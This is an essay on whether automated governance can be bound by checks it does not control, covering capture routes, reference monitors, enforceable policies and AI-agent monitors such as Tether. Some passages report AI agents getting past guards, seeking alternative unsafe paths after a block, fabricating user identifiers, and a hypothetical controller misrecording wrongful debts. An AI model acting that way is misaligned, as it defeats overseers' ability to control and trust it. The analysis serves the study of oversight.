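# Can AI-run governance be bound by a check it does not control?

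## What an admissibility check is and how it can be captured

Automated systems now make many decisions that officials used to make, such as scoring welfare claims, setting prices and sorting applications, and they often carry out the result without a person approving each case. Most of them work towards a simple goal, such as lower spending or shorter queues. An admissibility check is a test, separate from that goal, that determines whether an action or policy may go ahead at all. Under a fire code, for example, a block of flats without a second exit fails, however cheap the flats would have been.

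The philosopher Lazar (2024) argues in *Lecture I* that algorithmic power over people can be legitimate, provided it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority to use it. A goal such as lower spending addresses the ends at best, not the procedures or the authority. A separate check can help fill that gap, but only if neither the system it limits nor the people who run that system can control it.

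Suppose a welfare agency buys software to recover overpaid benefits. The software compares tax records with benefit payments, decides who owes what and sends out the letters. It is the controller, the automated system that chooses or carries out governing actions. The agency is the operator, meaning the people or organisation that own, run or direct the controller. The objective is whatever someone built or trained the controller to achieve, which here is saving money. Suppose also that the law allows a recovery policy only if it causes at most 100 wrongful debts, meaning demands for money that people do not owe. Testing policies against that limit is an admissibility check. The checker is whoever or whatever applies the test, such as a tribunal, an auditor or another program. The policies that pass make up the admissible set.

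Software checks of this kind already exist. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes one for AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next step and acts through tools such as a web search or a file reader. Text the agent reads can contain instructions that steer the model, so operators cannot rely on the model's choices alone. The operator installs a separate service, the policy decision point, which receives a description of a tool call before it runs (who is calling and in what role, which tool, which arguments, what target) and returns a decision based on that description.

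### A penalty and a gate

An agency that wants savings without wrongful debts can include a penalty for each wrongful debt in the objective, or it can set a limit outside the objective, called a gate. Suppose the controller can choose among three recovery policies.

| Policy | Savings (million) | Wrongful debts | Score with a penalty of 4,000 per debt (million) | Gate of at most 100 debts | Debts on record if 99% go down as "unproven" |
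|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | passes | 0 |
| B | 80 | 2,000 | 72 | fails | 20 |
| C | 120 | 10,000 | 80 | fails | 100 |

The penalty lowers C's total from 120 million to 80 million, which is still the highest. By this measure the agency has done well, even though ten thousand people get letters demanding money they do not owe. The gate removes B and C before anyone compares savings, leaving only A, which saves 50 million.

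A higher penalty would also have stopped C. Above 5,000 per debt, B scores highest, and above 15,000, A does. But to choose the right penalty, whoever sets it has to know how much the available policies would save. If a fourth policy saved 300 million, also with 10,000 wrongful debts, it would score 150 million at a penalty of 15,000 and beat all the others. The gate would exclude it for the same reason it excludes C.

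Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for using limits rather than fixed penalties when training neural networks. One of their arguments is that, unless the problem is convex, there may be no penalty that selects the best option within the limit. This happens in the table if B saves 60 million instead of 80 and the gate allows 2,000 wrongful debts. B is then the best policy that passes, since it saves more than A, but no penalty selects it. C scores highest when the penalty is below 7,000 per debt, and A scores highest when it is above 7,000.

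The other part is accountability. Outsiders can check and dispute the claim that a policy causes at most 100 wrongful debts, because it is either true or false, and anyone who raises the limit to 200 has visibly changed the rule. Cutting a penalty from 15,000 to 4,000 also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

Gates also have drawbacks. Ramirez and colleagues would keep penalties for soft preferences, where people want some trade-off, and they warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. A gate with a limit of 100 wrongful debts passes a policy that produces 100 and rejects one that produces 101, however much either saves. If no available policy passes, the agency must either stop or change the limit.

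Real policies have uncertain effects, so a check often has to work from forecasts. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating each policy many times over a range of possible futures. A policy is admissible if, for example, the share of runs that break a constraint and the average loss in the worst runs are at or below their respective thresholds. The method then picks the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. This is the gate from the table, except that the result also depends on the program that generates the futures, which somebody has to write.

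### When the controller keeps the count

Suppose the controller also does the counting. It must file each disputed debt as wrongful or unproven, and it files 99% of the wrongful ones as unproven. C's record then shows 100 wrongful debts, exactly the limit, so C passes. Nobody has changed the rule, and the checker has applied it correctly. A penalty would have worked no better, because 100 recorded debts at 4,000 each take only 0.4 million off C's score.

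This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when optimising a measure stops serving the true goal. They treat the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy, and show that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. With a heavy enough tail, pushing the measure further becomes either useless for the goal, which they call the weak Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong version. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the strong version as a negative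 correlation between measure and goal among the options that score highest on the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines "strong" more strictly, requiring that the goal sink to its minimum as optimisation continues.

A gate changes the setting somewhat, because the controller gains nothing from a record far below the limit but a lot from one just below it. Getting C through is worth 70 million more than settling for A. This can go wrong even if nobody plans a fraud, because wrongful debts bring in money. A controller that searches thousands of policies for the largest savings with a clean record will tend to choose policies whose wrongful debts don't appear in the record. This does little harm if no policy can hide more than a dozen, but in the heavy-tailed case a few policies can hide ten thousand, and the search is likely to find them.

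David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Regressional failure comes from the ordinary gap between the measure and the goal. Extremal failure occurs when the relation between them changes at extreme values. Causal failure occurs when changing the measure does not change the goal, because the measure does not cause the goal. Adversarial failure requires someone who games the measure. A search through policies can produce regressional and extremal failures without any intent to game the measure, but a controller that decides which debts count as "unproven" also has the means to produce adversarial failure.

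### Habitability as a gate

In *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (2026), Asker Bryld Staunæs applies the gate to whole systems of government. He wants a definition of democracy that remains meaningful in a world where, as he describes it, models and scores already direct much of public life and Albania lists an AI persona, Diella, as a minister of state.

A governance algorithm D, in his terms, takes in signals (votes, metrics, logs) and the present state of the world, and returns an operation such as a law, a budget or an enforcement setting. It runs on a substrate Σ: the power grids, platforms, institutions, archives and climate on which it depends. Each D gets three scores. Habitability, H(D), measures how well the substrate holds up under D. Contestability, C(D), which has nothing to do with policy C above, measures how far those whom the system governs can see and change what it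 does. Extension, E(D), measures how many of the people and other entities that the system already tracks or sorts have some standing to act back on it. Write 𝒟(Σ) for all the algorithms that are feasible on the substrate, and Hmin for a floor. The admissible set is then

𝒟_H(Σ) = { D ∈ 𝒟(Σ) : H(D) ≥ Hmin }.

Inside this set the order is lexicographic. D beats D′ if C(D) > C(D′), or if C(D) = C(D′) and E(D) > E(D′). An algorithm counts as democratic if it is admissible and no other admissible algorithm beats it. Algorithms below the floor are excluded from the comparison rather than ranked as less democratic, so an election system that wrecks the climate is inadmissible no matter how fair its ballots are.

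H measures how well D avoids collapse, not how well it does on average. Staunæs rates each state of the world between 0 and 1 and takes a window of several decades, T. He then finds the highest rating that D keeps the world at or above throughout the window, allowing for a small accepted probability of failure. H(D) is the result for the worst such window, so a breakdown after thirty good years still gives D a low score.

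Staunæs opposes maximising H because doing so would sacrifice political life for each further hundredth of safety. A rule that put the highest H first would choose an algorithm with an H of 0.81 that nobody can challenge over one with an H of 0.80 that citizens can readily challenge. With a floor of 0.70, both pass, and the challengeable one wins on contestability. Staunæs calls the outcome he fears safety-as-sovereignty and illustrates it with Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines run the world economy so benevolently that politicians can no longer tell whether their decisions are their own. He also rejects a weighted sum of the three scores, on grounds similar to the case against the penalty, because optimisation will exploit the weak points of any single number and the choice of weights becomes a "hidden sovereign".

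But someone also chooses the floor and the three scores. Staunæs concedes that people will game them and that his proposal "does not defeat Goodhart's law". He wants to keep the evaluators, the procedures that produce the scores, open to public challenge. He argues that anyone who claims to implement democracy should write the metrics down so that others can criticise, copy and recompute them. Hmin and T would be in a configuration file under version control, where each change is a political act that anyone can inspect.

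That protects well against quiet changes to the floor but much less well against open ones. A version history shows who changed the floor and when, but it does not determine who may change it. An operator with a loyal majority can revise the check through the same procedure that was meant for citizens. A floor that nobody can change would prevent this, but it would also preserve every mistake in the original index. Staunæs rules it out because he wants the gate's own parameters to be as contestable as everything else. The check's protection therefore depends heavily on the amendment rule, the procedure for lawfully changing the check. Staunæs requires revision to be open, but he does not say how many people, or which people, it should take to change the floor.

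An operator may also want to raise the floor. If Hmin rises until only the incumbent system clears it, there is nothing else to rank by contestability, and the incumbent wins by default even if nobody can challenge it.

### Whose aims a captured check follows

A check is captured when its verdicts follow the aims of the controller or the operator instead of the check's own standard. The term comes from the study of regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could look for it in the statutes. The proper aim is easier to identify for an admissibility check than for most regulation,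 because the check has a stated standard, such as the limit of 100.

The definition's reference to intent is hard to apply when the regulated party is a machine. A controller may happen to find policies with clean records without intending anything, and the verdicts would still serve its objective. It therefore matters whose aims the controller is pursuing. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted wants a hiring program free of racial bias and deletes race from the data, but the program infers race from names and addresses and reproduces the bias, so it fails to pursue his goal. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement and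 keeps running it after learning that it is increasing political polarisation. The system does what he wants but harms other people.

Capture divides along the same line. If the agency sincerely wants the limit of 100 to hold, but the controller's search for savings defeats the count, then the machine's objective has captured the check. The agency has been deceived too, and has every reason to repair the count once it finds out. If the agency's director wants policy C and invents the category "unproven" to get it, then the operator has captured the check, and an obedient controller makes matters worse. Better tools for supervising the software would help an agency in Ted's position, but they would not help the public if the agency is in Mark's.

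The distinction is not always clear in practice. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these may be different parties. For example, a contractor who earns a share of the money recovered may want C when the agency does not. Both kinds of capture can happen together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on AI systems that companies use internally, describes two separate scenarios with common roots, one in which humans lose control of a system and one in which a few people gain power through privileged access to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a government can gain control at the people's expense, and that several parties can lose control at once. An agency that welcomes a flattering count may later find that it no longer knows which debts are real either.

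A bad verdict does not prove capture of either kind. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers allege capture too quickly. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. People have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the commission had been captured, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They accept that capture is real, and think the evidence strongly suggests that reformers can limit it. In the benefits case, an independent recount of a sample of "unproven" debts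 would be better evidence than a bad verdict. If the errors fall about equally for and against the agency, the check is careless, but if nearly all of them favour the agency, capture becomes a serious hypothesis and the next step is to establish how it happened.

### Six routes of capture

A check can become ineffective at any stage, from writing its rule to carrying out its verdict. The examples below all concern the benefits agency, which has a limit of 100 wrongful debts and wants larger savings than policy A offers.

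1. Edited rule: the agency has the limit raised from 100 wrongful debts to 10,000, and C passes.
2. Bypass: the agency labels C a pilot scheme and runs it without submitting it to the checker.
3. Evidence from the checked party: the controller keeps the count and files 99% of the wrongful debts as unproven.
4. Pre-selected options: the controller never submits A, and the checker, who sees only B, C and a halt to all recovery, waives the limit for B.
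5. Influenced checker: the reviewers hope for their next job at the agency and give it the benefit of every doubt.
6. Ignored verdict: the checker rejects C, and the agency goes on sending the letters.

Some ways of capturing the check leave evidence that an outsider can find. Editing the rule changes its text, bypassing the check leaves a policy without a verdict, and ignoring a verdict leaves it without effect. The other ways are harder to detect because the file can look complete, with an unaltered rule, a properly appointed checker and a signed approval.

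Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, traces this quieter pattern through the history of imperial China, where emperors kept the formal right to decide while real power moved to the people who handled their documents. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. In a cruder case under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu sees a modern counterpart in software that retrieves, ranks and summarises information and drafts documents for an official who still signs them, since approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it.

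Niu also looked for signs of this in cross-national data from 2016 to 2024. States with more administrative capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for the growth of their AI sectors. These states may absorb failures before anyone outside notices, or they may simply have fewer of them. Niu presents the analysis only as a plausibility probe.

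Influencing a checker rarely requires a threat or a bribe. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the ordinary channels: the regulated side knows more than the regulator, staff move back and forth between regulator and industry, and the industry influences which issues come up for decision. Adding a second checker to watch the first leaves the problem of who checks the second.

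Evidence is easier to move outside the checked party's control. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent may take a consequential action only when an outside authority has attested each precondition, for instance that a licence is valid, and that any third party should be able to recheck the decision afterwards. For the benefits agency, this could mean that the tax office confirms a person's income and a tribunal reports which debts it has struck down, so that the controller no longer writes its own record. The strength of this protection depends on how separate the tax office and the tribunal are from the agency, and on whether the agency can send its letters without the attestations.

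## What a check can enforce by construction

If every letter had to pass through a program that checked for the attestations, the benefits agency could not send letters without them. Computer security has a standard design for such a program, called the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to reach files above their clearance. Operating systems at the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code could read or change anything in memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give such a user control of the whole machine.

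A reference monitor makes access decisions in one place. When a program asks to read or change something, the monitor compares the request with a list of what the user may do, then allows or blocks it. Anderson set three conditions for the monitor. It must run on every request, including those from the operating system itself. It must be tamper-proof, so that nobody can alter it by program or by hand. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

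Suppose the agency puts a reference monitor between the controller and the outgoing post. The table applies Anderson's conditions to the six routes of capture.

| Route | What the conditions achieve | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited rule | Tamper-proofing stops the controller from rewriting the monitor | Whoever administers the limit can still change it |
| Bypass | Running on every request means that no letter leaves the system unchecked | Letters can leave through another system, such as a contractor's |
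| Evidence from the checked party | Nothing | The monitor works from whatever records it receives |
| Pre-selected options | Nothing | The monitor sees only what someone submits |
| Influenced checker | A small, tested program leaves little room for favours or hidden exceptions | People still write the rule and set the limit |
| Ignored verdict | A refusal stops the letter by itself | Staff may switch the monitor off or post the letter by hand |

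A tamper-proof monitor still lets an authorized administrator change its limits. Anderson expected permissions to change frequently and placed the programs that maintain them inside the protected part of the system, so an administrator who raises the limit from 100 wrongful debts to 10,000 is using the monitor as intended. Anderson could also assume that the computer's owner, the Air Force, wanted the monitor to work. But an agency whose director wants policy C is both the owner and the adversary. The design therefore protects much better against the controller than against the operator, unless someone outside the agency holds the administrator's account.

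### What a monitor can do by stopping

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules can be enforced by a monitor that checks each step a system is about to take and can only allow it or halt the system. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far, but not about what the system would do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

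It follows that a rule must meet three conditions. One can tell whether a run of the system breaks the rule by looking at that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. And every breach shows up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, in the narrow sense that nothing forbidden ever happens. Write Γ for the set of runs that the rule permits, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Then Γ is a safety property if

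σ ∉ Γ ⟹ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

A monitor can enforce the rule that the agency may send no debt notice without a verified income record, because any breach has a definite moment, when a notice is about to go to a person with no record on file. The monitor keeps a list of people with records and blocks any notice to someone who is not on it. For this to work, the definition of "notice" must cover every way the agency can pursue a debt. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it. If the agency can recover money by text message or deduct it from the next payment, a monitor that recognises only letters will miss both.

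A monitor can't enforce the rule that every appeal eventually gets an answer. However long a claimant has waited, the answer could still come tomorrow, so no finite history breaks the rule and the monitor never has grounds to act. Halting the agency would only make an answer less likely. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a shop that has taken payment from doing anything else before it delivers, but it can't make the shop deliver.

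A deadline such as "within 30 days" creates a definite moment of breach, but the monitor can't prevent the breach, because halting the agency doesn't stop time. Schneider's remedy is to count the system's steps instead of seconds. For example, a rule could allow the agency to send at most 500 new debt notices between the filing of an appeal and its answer. The monitor can enforce that by blocking the 501st. An agency that wants to keep collecting then has a strong reason to answer appeals, but one willing to stop collecting can still leave a claimant waiting forever.

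Monitors that can delay an action can enforce somewhat more. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this by queuing each payment until its confirmation arrives. A gate that must immediately allow or block an irreversible payment cannot enforce the rule without also blocking payments whose confirmation was on its way. The agency could likewise hold each notice until an official has attached the reasons, but delaying actions cannot produce an answer to an appeal.

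The rule that error rates must be equal across groups fails for another reason. Suppose 5% of the notices sent to migrants are wrong, and 1% of those sent to everyone else. That difference can't be found in any single file, because it depends on what happened in all of them. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use that name for rules about the whole set of a system's possible runs. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

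What a monitor can enforce depends largely on what counts as a run. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the mean response time within each run is an ordinary rule about single runs. So a monitor that records the agency's whole year as one run can apply a rule such as "once each group has had 1,000 decisions, stop if the error rates differ by more than two percentage points". This rule is useful, but weaker than requiring equal error rates. Errors also tend to be discovered on appeal, long after the letter has been sent, so the monitor can stop further letters but cannot prevent the gap in error rates from opening.

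Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found the same gap in the guards that now screen AI agents' actions. In their example, an assistant arranges meetings and may tell others when its user is free. Its offers must not depend on why the user is busy, for instance whether a blocked hour is a confidential job interview. This means that if the user's free hours are the same in two runs, the assistant's offers must be the same too. Breaking this rule takes two runs, so no single run can break it. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run therefore catches no violations, however intelligent it is.

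They also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved nearly all the individual actions but flagged the violation when shown the two runs side by side. None of the six guard systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes this comparison. An auditor could do so for the agency by submitting pairs of test files that differ only in nationality. The auditor would need access to the controller, and if the controller's decisions are partly random, a few pairs would give only statistical evidence.

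A monitor that blocks every action also enforces any safety property, because a system that does nothing can't do anything forbidden. Schneider's result is about what a check can prevent and doesn't address how much useful work the system can still do.

### Checks that look ahead

A fund holds 5 million, has no income and must pay a debt of 4 million next month. Its check requires that the balance never fall below zero. Today the fund proposes to spend 3 million, which would leave 2 million, so the proposal passes. Next month the fund is 2 million short, and nothing it could decide in the meantime would prevent this. The check applied its rule correctly at every step but did not prevent the outcome the rule forbids.

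The monitor controls spending but not when the debt falls due, so it has to act before then. The balance must be at least 0 after the debt is paid, so it must be at least 4 million just before the payment, and therefore at least 4 million after today's spending. A sound check refuses any spending above 1 million today.

Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, generalises this calculation. Let K be the set of states that satisfy the constraint, here the balances of zero or more. The viability kernel is the part of K from which a way forward still exists:

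Viab(K) = { x ∈ K : some sequence of actions starting at x keeps the state in K at every later date }.

With finitely many states, one can find the kernel by elimination. One starts with K and deletes every state from which all actions lead outside the set. These deletions can leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so one repeats the step until there are no more states to delete. A sound check then permits an action only if the next state lies in the kernel, which is stricter than requiring it to lie in K.

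If the fund also owed 3 million in the following month, it would need 7 million today. With 5 million, it still satisfies the constraint but is already outside the kernel. A check that can only refuse spending cannot rescue it, so somebody has to put in money or renegotiate the debts.

Administrations can leave the kernel in less obvious ways. Suppose the agency dismisses its last caseworkers and discards its paper files. It breaks no rule on appeals that day, because the software is working. When the software fails a year later, nobody is left who can decide an appeal, and hiring takes months. A check that tests one decision at a time would have allowed each dismissal.

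Engineers have built the same idea into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some of those errors can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, a separate program that permits only safe actions during both learning and use. In the paper's example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow the car long before the edge, because by the time anything abnormal is detectable it is too late to brake.

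The designer builds the shield from a safety rule written in a formal language and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the interaction between the system and its environment as a game in which the environment moves first and the system responds. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield blocks an action only if it would take the system out of that region, and otherwise lets the learner pursue its reward.

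A shield can be placed after the learner, where it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, or before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. The second arrangement is relevant to pre-selected options because the shield determines which options are on the list. If an agency's shield had listed every recovery policy within the limit, the agency could not have left out policy A, though the shield's designer would have had to know that A existed.

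The shield does not depend on how the learner works, which is a great advantage when the learner is a neural network that nobody fully understands. But it relies heavily on a model of the environment, which must include everything the real environment might do. If the fund's debt could turn out to be 4 or 5 million, the shield must plan for 5 million and refuse all spending. If the designer left out the possibility of 5 million, the shield permits spending of 1 million and the fund may fail, even though the proof contains no mistake. Some later work, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), accepts some risk instead of ruling it out, but the probabilities also have to come from a model.

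The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems such as aircraft, pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A switch monitors the state of the system. It leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still recover from the next state, and gives control to the simple one just before that stops being true.

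A shield requires that some safe course exists, whereas Simplex requires that one particular fallback works. It is easier to show that one fallback works, but the recoverable region may be smaller, so the switch may intervene earlier. Simplex also assumes that the engineers modelled the physical system well enough to compute that region, that the sensors report the true state and that the handover happens in time. The agency's fallback would be its old manual procedure, which works only while the agency still employs enough people to run it.

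How far this carries over to government depends on the model. A conservative model of a fund's cash, staffing levels or a backlog of appeals seems feasible, because few things affect them and the worst case is easy to state. A conservative model of how claimants, courts and landlords will respond to a new benefits policy would probably have to allow for so many possibilities that the shield would refuse nearly every action. Proposals for gatekeepers around advanced AI face the same problem on a larger scale. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the monitors now available for AI agents as the best mix of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but finds that they offer guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. Methods that search further ahead have to consider too many states in tasks of realistic size.

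### Why some harmless programs must fail the check

A check may also have to approve a whole program in advance, such as a new version of the controller. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits such checks. It covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

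No checker can determine, for every program the agency might run, whether it will ever send a debt notice without an income record. Suppose one could. Take any program Q that sends nothing, and add a last line that sends such a notice. The combined program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether any Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The strict impossibility doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but they have far too many states to search.

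The theorem does not apply to a reference monitor, because the monitor examines only the next step and does not predict what the program will do. It does apply to a check that approves programs in advance, so a check of this kind that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program will refuse some harmless ones.

One response is to make the program's author, rather than the checker, prove that the program obeys the rule. In proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme that Schneider discusses, a program arrives with this proof, and the recipient's computer checks it before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one can be very hard, and a harmless program is still rejected if its author can't find one.

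Another response is to write the rules in a language too limited for Turing's problem to arise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a language designed for querying databases, to write rules for AI agents. Given a finite set of facts, a Datalog check always finishes and gives the same verdict. Datalog can still follow long chains of influence. For example, one of the paper's rules blocks any outgoing email that depends, through any number of intermediate steps, on both an untrusted document and a secret file. The agency could use a similar rule to block any policy whose debt count depends on a classification that the controller itself made, which would have caught the "unproven" debts.

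Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes every action passes through the monitor, the facts the monitor receives are true, and the policy expresses what its author wanted. They also exclude policies that authorise changes to the policy itself. The Datalog check therefore cannot secure the evidence it relies on or the rule for amending the policy.

Ray asked whether a program can determine if a given set of rules would ever block anything. This matters because an operator who wants a check in name only could write a rule so intricate that nobody notices it never blocks anything. Ray proved that no general test exists if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero. A test does exist for a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules may compare them only with fixed numbers. This language can express spending caps, quotas per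 person, a ban on acting after someone withdraws permission, and limits such as "at most 100 wrongful debts". An outside body could therefore require the agency to write its limits in such a language, and then test whether they can ever block a policy.

### Monitors for AI agents

The most thorough recent application of these ideas is *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor from Google DeepMind and its collaborators for agents that write software and run commands on a computer. It is often unclear from a command's text what it will do, so Tether first runs it in an isolated copy of the file system, records what it reads, writes and tries to send, and applies the changes to the real system only if the policy permits all of them.

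Tether also keeps labels on files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory passed its "sensitive" label to the report. A guard that checked each command by itself would have to allow both uploads or block both, since the commands are identical.

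The team wrote the policy in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for machine-checked proofs. They proved seven guarantees for sequences of actions of any length, for example that data labelled secret never reaches an outside host. They also proved that if one policy requires another, no permissive rule added later can override a refusal by the required one. This matters for capture because a legislature could fix a required policy and let an agency add rules, and the agency could not weaken that policy as long as it cannot delete the requirement.

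On two benchmarks of software tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in which it could trace every action. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Some of these false alarms follow from the kind of limit that Rice described. No general method can reconstruct from a program's system calls exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. In 17 of the 74 cases, the agent had only searched a whole disk, and Tether assumed that it had read the secret files along the way.

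Attacks are rare, and if one run in a thousand is an attack, a false-positive rate of 4.7% means that the monitor stops about 47 harmless runs for every malicious one. The people who deal with the stoppages may soon expect false alarms. The rate might also be higher outside the benchmarks, since Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks before measuring the rate on them.

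The proofs are also limited to abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". The step that translates a computer's raw activity into those actions has been tested but not proved correct. An AI agent instructed to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. Each success exposed a specific bug that the team could fix permanently, which is an advantage over using a language model as the guard, but nobody has proved that no bugs remain.

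The proofs do not cover anything that calls for judgement. In 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other, seeing whether anything was wrong would require understanding the content, for example when an agent with permission to edit a file writes something malicious into it. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can handle such cases. Benefits decisions involve many of them. A program can verify that an income record exists and carries the tax office's signature, but whether a claimant "lives with a partner" is a matter of interpretation.

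Designers usually have a language model answer such questions, which makes the guarantee statistical. Ray tested 23 models as judges of whether a request to an AI agent was malicious, and used a standard method to set each model's threshold so that it would miss at most 5% of violations. Every resulting threshold blocked all requests, partly because the test set contained only 35 violations. In a separate experiment, a small model guarding a live agent cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

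Blocking also changes what the agent tries next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without that guard, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports similar behaviour in other tests, where models looked for another unsafe path after a guard blocked the direct one, or made up user identifiers to pass an authentication check. A log of what an unguarded system does is therefore not enough to predict how well a guard will work.

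When a monitor can't stop an action in time, a reliable record is the next best safeguard. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) takes its name from proof-carrying code but uses "proof" in a weaker sense. Each action carries a certificate that grows at five checkpoints. The system determines whether the action is admissible, then opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the action, waits for human approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome. Others can later replay the record to check whether the same inputs still lead to the same decision. This makes unannounced changes to the policy easier to detect, but it doesn't prove that the action was permissible.

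Wang, who works for a company, tested the scheme on 96 cases, and it sent every one to the right treatment (allow, simulate first, ask a person or block). A simple set of fixed rules got 58% right. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Wang has not released the cases or the exact thresholds. The weaker but more informative result is that only about half of the expected records from the surrounding software arrived, because the test included systems that report an action only after carrying it out.

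Each certificate therefore also records how much control the approval step had over the action. In the strongest class, the monitor could hold the action until someone approved it. In the "observe only" class, the evidence arrived after the action, too late for anyone to prevent it. A tribunal reviewing the benefits agency's files could then distinguish a debt notice that had waited for a signature from one sent before anyone looked at it.

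## Why a checker may stop being independent

A tribunal that finds an agency's notice went out before anyone looked at it must still be willing to act. If the tribunal's members hope for favours from the agency, someone has to watch them, and then perhaps someone has to watch the watcher. Hurwicz (2007) discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*.

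In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The Roman satirist Juvenal thought the guards that husbands post to watch their wives were no more trustworthy than the wives. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, and as Hurwicz puts it, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

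Economists sometimes call a set of rules self-enforcing if it leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. In the lecture, Hurwicz objected that this definition covers only moves the rules permit. A checker who may approve or reject a policy can also approve it in return for a job, and the analysis has to include that move. Enforcement succeeds if breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, given everything people could actually do.

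Hurwicz thought that the regress often ends after a few steps. Some devices need no guard, such as those in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. (A monitor that blocks unattested letters is a device of this kind.) Some people have ethical reasons for wanting the rules followed, and enough power or respect to discourage corruption in others. Hurwicz called them intervenors and thought that they existed but were rare. Ambition can also lead people to act against corruption. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials arranged a sting that advanced their own careers and protected them from blame.

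Elections can put the public at the top of the chain. If a corrupt agency's supervisors are elected, voters can remove them, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the agency honest. This requires free elections, which Hurwicz assumed, and voters who find out what happened and care about it. Under policy C, ten thousand people receive wrongful demands while everyone else shares the savings, so a majority might be content to keep the supervisors who allowed it.

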